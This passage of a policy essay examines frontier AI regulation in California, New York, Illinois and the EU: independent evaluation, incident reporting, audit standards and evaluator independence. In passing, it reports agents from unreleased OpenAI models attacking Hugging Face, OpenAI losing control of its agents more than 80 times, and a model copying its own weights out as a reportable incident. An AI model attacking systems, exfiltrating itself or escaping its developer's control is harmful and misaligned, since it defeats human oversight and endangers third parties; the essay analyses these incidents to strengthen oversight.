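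The second kind of check is closer to what METR has done voluntarily for Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed making something like it compulsory. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an independent evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the analysis was rigorous and the redactions were appropriate, and state whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Such a review could catch weak tests and poorly supported conclusions even if the company had kept every promise.

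California's November recommendations go further, calling for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing before deployment matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models OpenAI hadn't released. The Assure Act, a bill introduced the following month, would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

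Mandatory testing could also change the incentives in the earlier payoff example, where neither developer had a financial reason to look harder for dangers in its model. If an outsider tests both models thoroughly, neither developer can gain an advantage by not looking. Both earn less than they would have with two clean reports, but the public learns that both models are dangerous.

SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require any of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out." StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws as a framework for verifiers and a register of auditors, which is more accurate than CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both laws would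 become much more important if legislators adopted the November recommendations, because California would then need auditors it could trust.

A June 2026 congressional discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and whether their frameworks are adequate. Congress had not enacted it or any rival frontier AI bill by early December.

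An evaluator also needs a right of access to models, because otherwise a developer can refuse access to one whose last report it disliked. Britain's AISI has tested many frontier models, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in British law.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

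The clearest defect in SB 53 is that officials may never hear about a dangerous event if nobody gets hurt. The November recommendations would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider scope matters much more. The Hugging Face attack apparently fell outside the definition of a reportable incident, so a shorter deadline alone wouldn't have led to a report.

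New York's 72-hour reporting deadline has the same limitation. MultiState found the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical, so New York may learn about the same few events sooner but still not learn about the others.

The EU's code looks broader. Its deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is injured. This includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. The attack on Hugging Face resembles this category more than it resembles anything in SB 53, though it isn't clear that the code would apply to an experimental model that OpenAI had never offered in Europe.

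A company can report only what it notices, so a wider definition of reportable incidents works best alongside a duty to monitor. Whistleblowers can also provide information, and California's recommendations would extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This could alert officials to a risky change in how a company builds its models before the change causes an incident.

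OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for shared measurements and incident-reporting protocols. A shared protocol would let officials in several countries combine their reports and see, for example, that three companies had lost control of agents through the same flaw in a testing tool. But if developers write the protocol, they will have some influence over which failures count as incidents.

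### Somebody to read the reports

A wider definition could bring in many reports. Bonta says OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Singer and colleagues therefore treat sorting urgent reports from routine ones as one of the main problems California has to solve. Better reports won't help if no one reads them, and SB 53 doesn't require any agency to analyze companies' frameworks.

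The state wouldn't need a large staff to review these filings. Suppose five big developers each file a framework, four internal-use summaries and four transparency reports a year. If a specialist needs two weeks for each of those 45 documents, the work takes 90 weeks, or about two people's time. If the state also receives 200 incident reports and spends two working days on each, it needs nearly two more people. These numbers are invented, but even if the real workload is three times as large, the state needs only about a dozen people. Hiring people who understand frontier models on a government salary may be harder than funding the positions.

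New York has provided for this most explicitly. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that the law would create an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and report annually. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that know more about their risks than it does. It won't be clear whether the new office can attract AI specialists until it has been operating for a while.

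California has some expertise too. OES now employs one of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, and SB 813's commission can convene working groups. The emergency shutdown power the state recommended in November would make the need for in-house experts more urgent. If a developer refused to contain a model and insisted that the danger was over, officials would need someone who could tell within hours whether that claim was plausible.

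### When the test goes out of date

The most common objection to standards is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. *Trust but Verify* warns that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies, and AI tests quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's much harder network in every completed run. If California had written the first network into a standard that spring, by the end of the year the test might have been too easy to distinguish the best models.

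SB 813's commission would have to review its standards at least once a year, which would have been too slow in that case. It's safer for a standard to specify things that don't go out of date. For example, it could require developers to report the number of attempts, the computing power per attempt, the tools available and who chose the test. That rule would have worked equally well for both networks, and evaluators could then replace the test as often as needed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a legislature that wants a minimum level of safety eventually has to decide what counts as passing.

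A company can also fill in a fixed form mechanically, and xAI may already have done this. The vague passage that replaced its measurable limit on dishonesty closely follows the wording of the EU's code, which directs companies to apply systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk and to include a safety margin. Companies are supposed to define those criteria, but xAI's passage only repeats the instruction. The more detailed standard therefore seems to have helped make xAI's framework less informative.

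This is a good argument against standards made up of headings and abstract nouns. It is less persuasive against standards that require numbers, because if a company is asked how many attempts it made, "an appropriate number" is obviously an incomplete answer. But numbers can also be uninformative, and someone has to reject bad answers, which is another reason to pair a standard with staff or auditors.

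### Too few auditors

In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed AB 1405 and called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but few exist yet for frontier AI.

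The objection is partly circular, because without required audits fewer firms have a reason to train auditors, and the shortage then becomes an argument against requiring audits. The same letter said auditors should have credentials, be independent and face consequences for misconduct. AB 1405, the bill the groups were opposing, deals with several of these concerns. Illinois's 2028 start date is a reasonable compromise, since future auditors can expect a market and have time to prepare.

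The shortage also depends on how many companies need an audit. Only a handful of developers are large enough for the Illinois law to cover, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has twelve members. That may be enough to audit each developer's compliance once a year, but it clearly isn't enough to test every AI company continuously. If California takes the November recommendations literally, it will have to start with the most dangerous models.

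The Chamber made a similar complaint about SB 813's commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transportation and every other field. This is a fair criticism of such a broad commission, but it would apply less to a smaller body that wrote standards only for frontier models.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they test, an arrangement CalMatters examined in October 2026 in an article Lost Coast Outpost republished as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The same month, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships"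 with the developers, Lost Coast Outpost reported in November.

The evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with frontier companies, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. It also recommends that each company use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

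Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who scorns predictions that AI will destroy humanity, doesn't think the Forum's members are independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces their ties to the industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and people who move between organizations. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties make it harder for an outsider to trust a reassuring result, but they don't prove that an evaluation is biased, and former employees of AI companies are among the few people qualified to do the work.

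Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds that the employment check in the Forum's longer independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. AB 1405 closes part of the employment loophole. In the 2025 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, an auditor couldn't audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months, or take a job there for 12 months after the audit. But the company could still choose and pay its auditor, so the auditor could still hope to be hired again.

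The November recommendations address that hope. California would license verifiers, revoke the licenses of those that weren't independent or competent enough, and consider having state officials assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire their own. The last idea resembles the random assignment in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became much more truthful under a package of reforms. The pool of AI evaluators is far smaller. If only three organizations can run a serious biological test and one has a conflict of interest, officials have two to choose from, and each developer will get to know both.

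Assignment also doesn't settle who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce their dependence on developers and donors. California's recommendations include a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster.

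Voluntary arrangements leave the developer to solve these problems. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to admitting independent evaluators will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator with a legal right to enter, a revocable state license and a guaranteed fee would be in a stronger position than one who relies on any company's invitation, however sincere the company is.

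### Did disclosure fail, or finish its first job?

One reading of the move toward standards is that disclosure failed. Newsroom America quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra as saying that trust is earned through "verification, not pinky promises." On this view, California didn't need a year of disclosures to learn that verification was necessary. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reported that the working group's draft had already asked for independent evaluation in March 2025, and legislators put an audit in SB 53 but later removed it. The evidence that moved the governor came mostly from incidents the law didn't require anyone to report. California therefore spent a year without checks that its own advisers had recommended, and learned little from SB 53 that it couldn't have learned otherwise.

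SB 53's defenders can answer that they never offered disclosure as a permanent substitute for stricter rules. Singer and colleagues write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter." Developers have also changed their minds. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious which testing standards would be appropriate and that the way to find out was to try some. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules because risks that had been abstract were "clearly here." If the purpose of acting early was to be ready when the evidence arrived, SB 53 gave California published frameworks, legal definitions and a reporting office to build on.

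The second reading is right that auditors would have little to do without a written, enforceable framework. Illinois, for example, largely copied SB 53's framework and then required an outside auditor to check whether companies followed it.

But Illinois also weakens the argument that disclosure had to come first. Its legislature passed the framework and audit requirements together in May 2026, less than five months after SB 53's main duties began and two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators can't have learned much from California's disclosures by then, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway.
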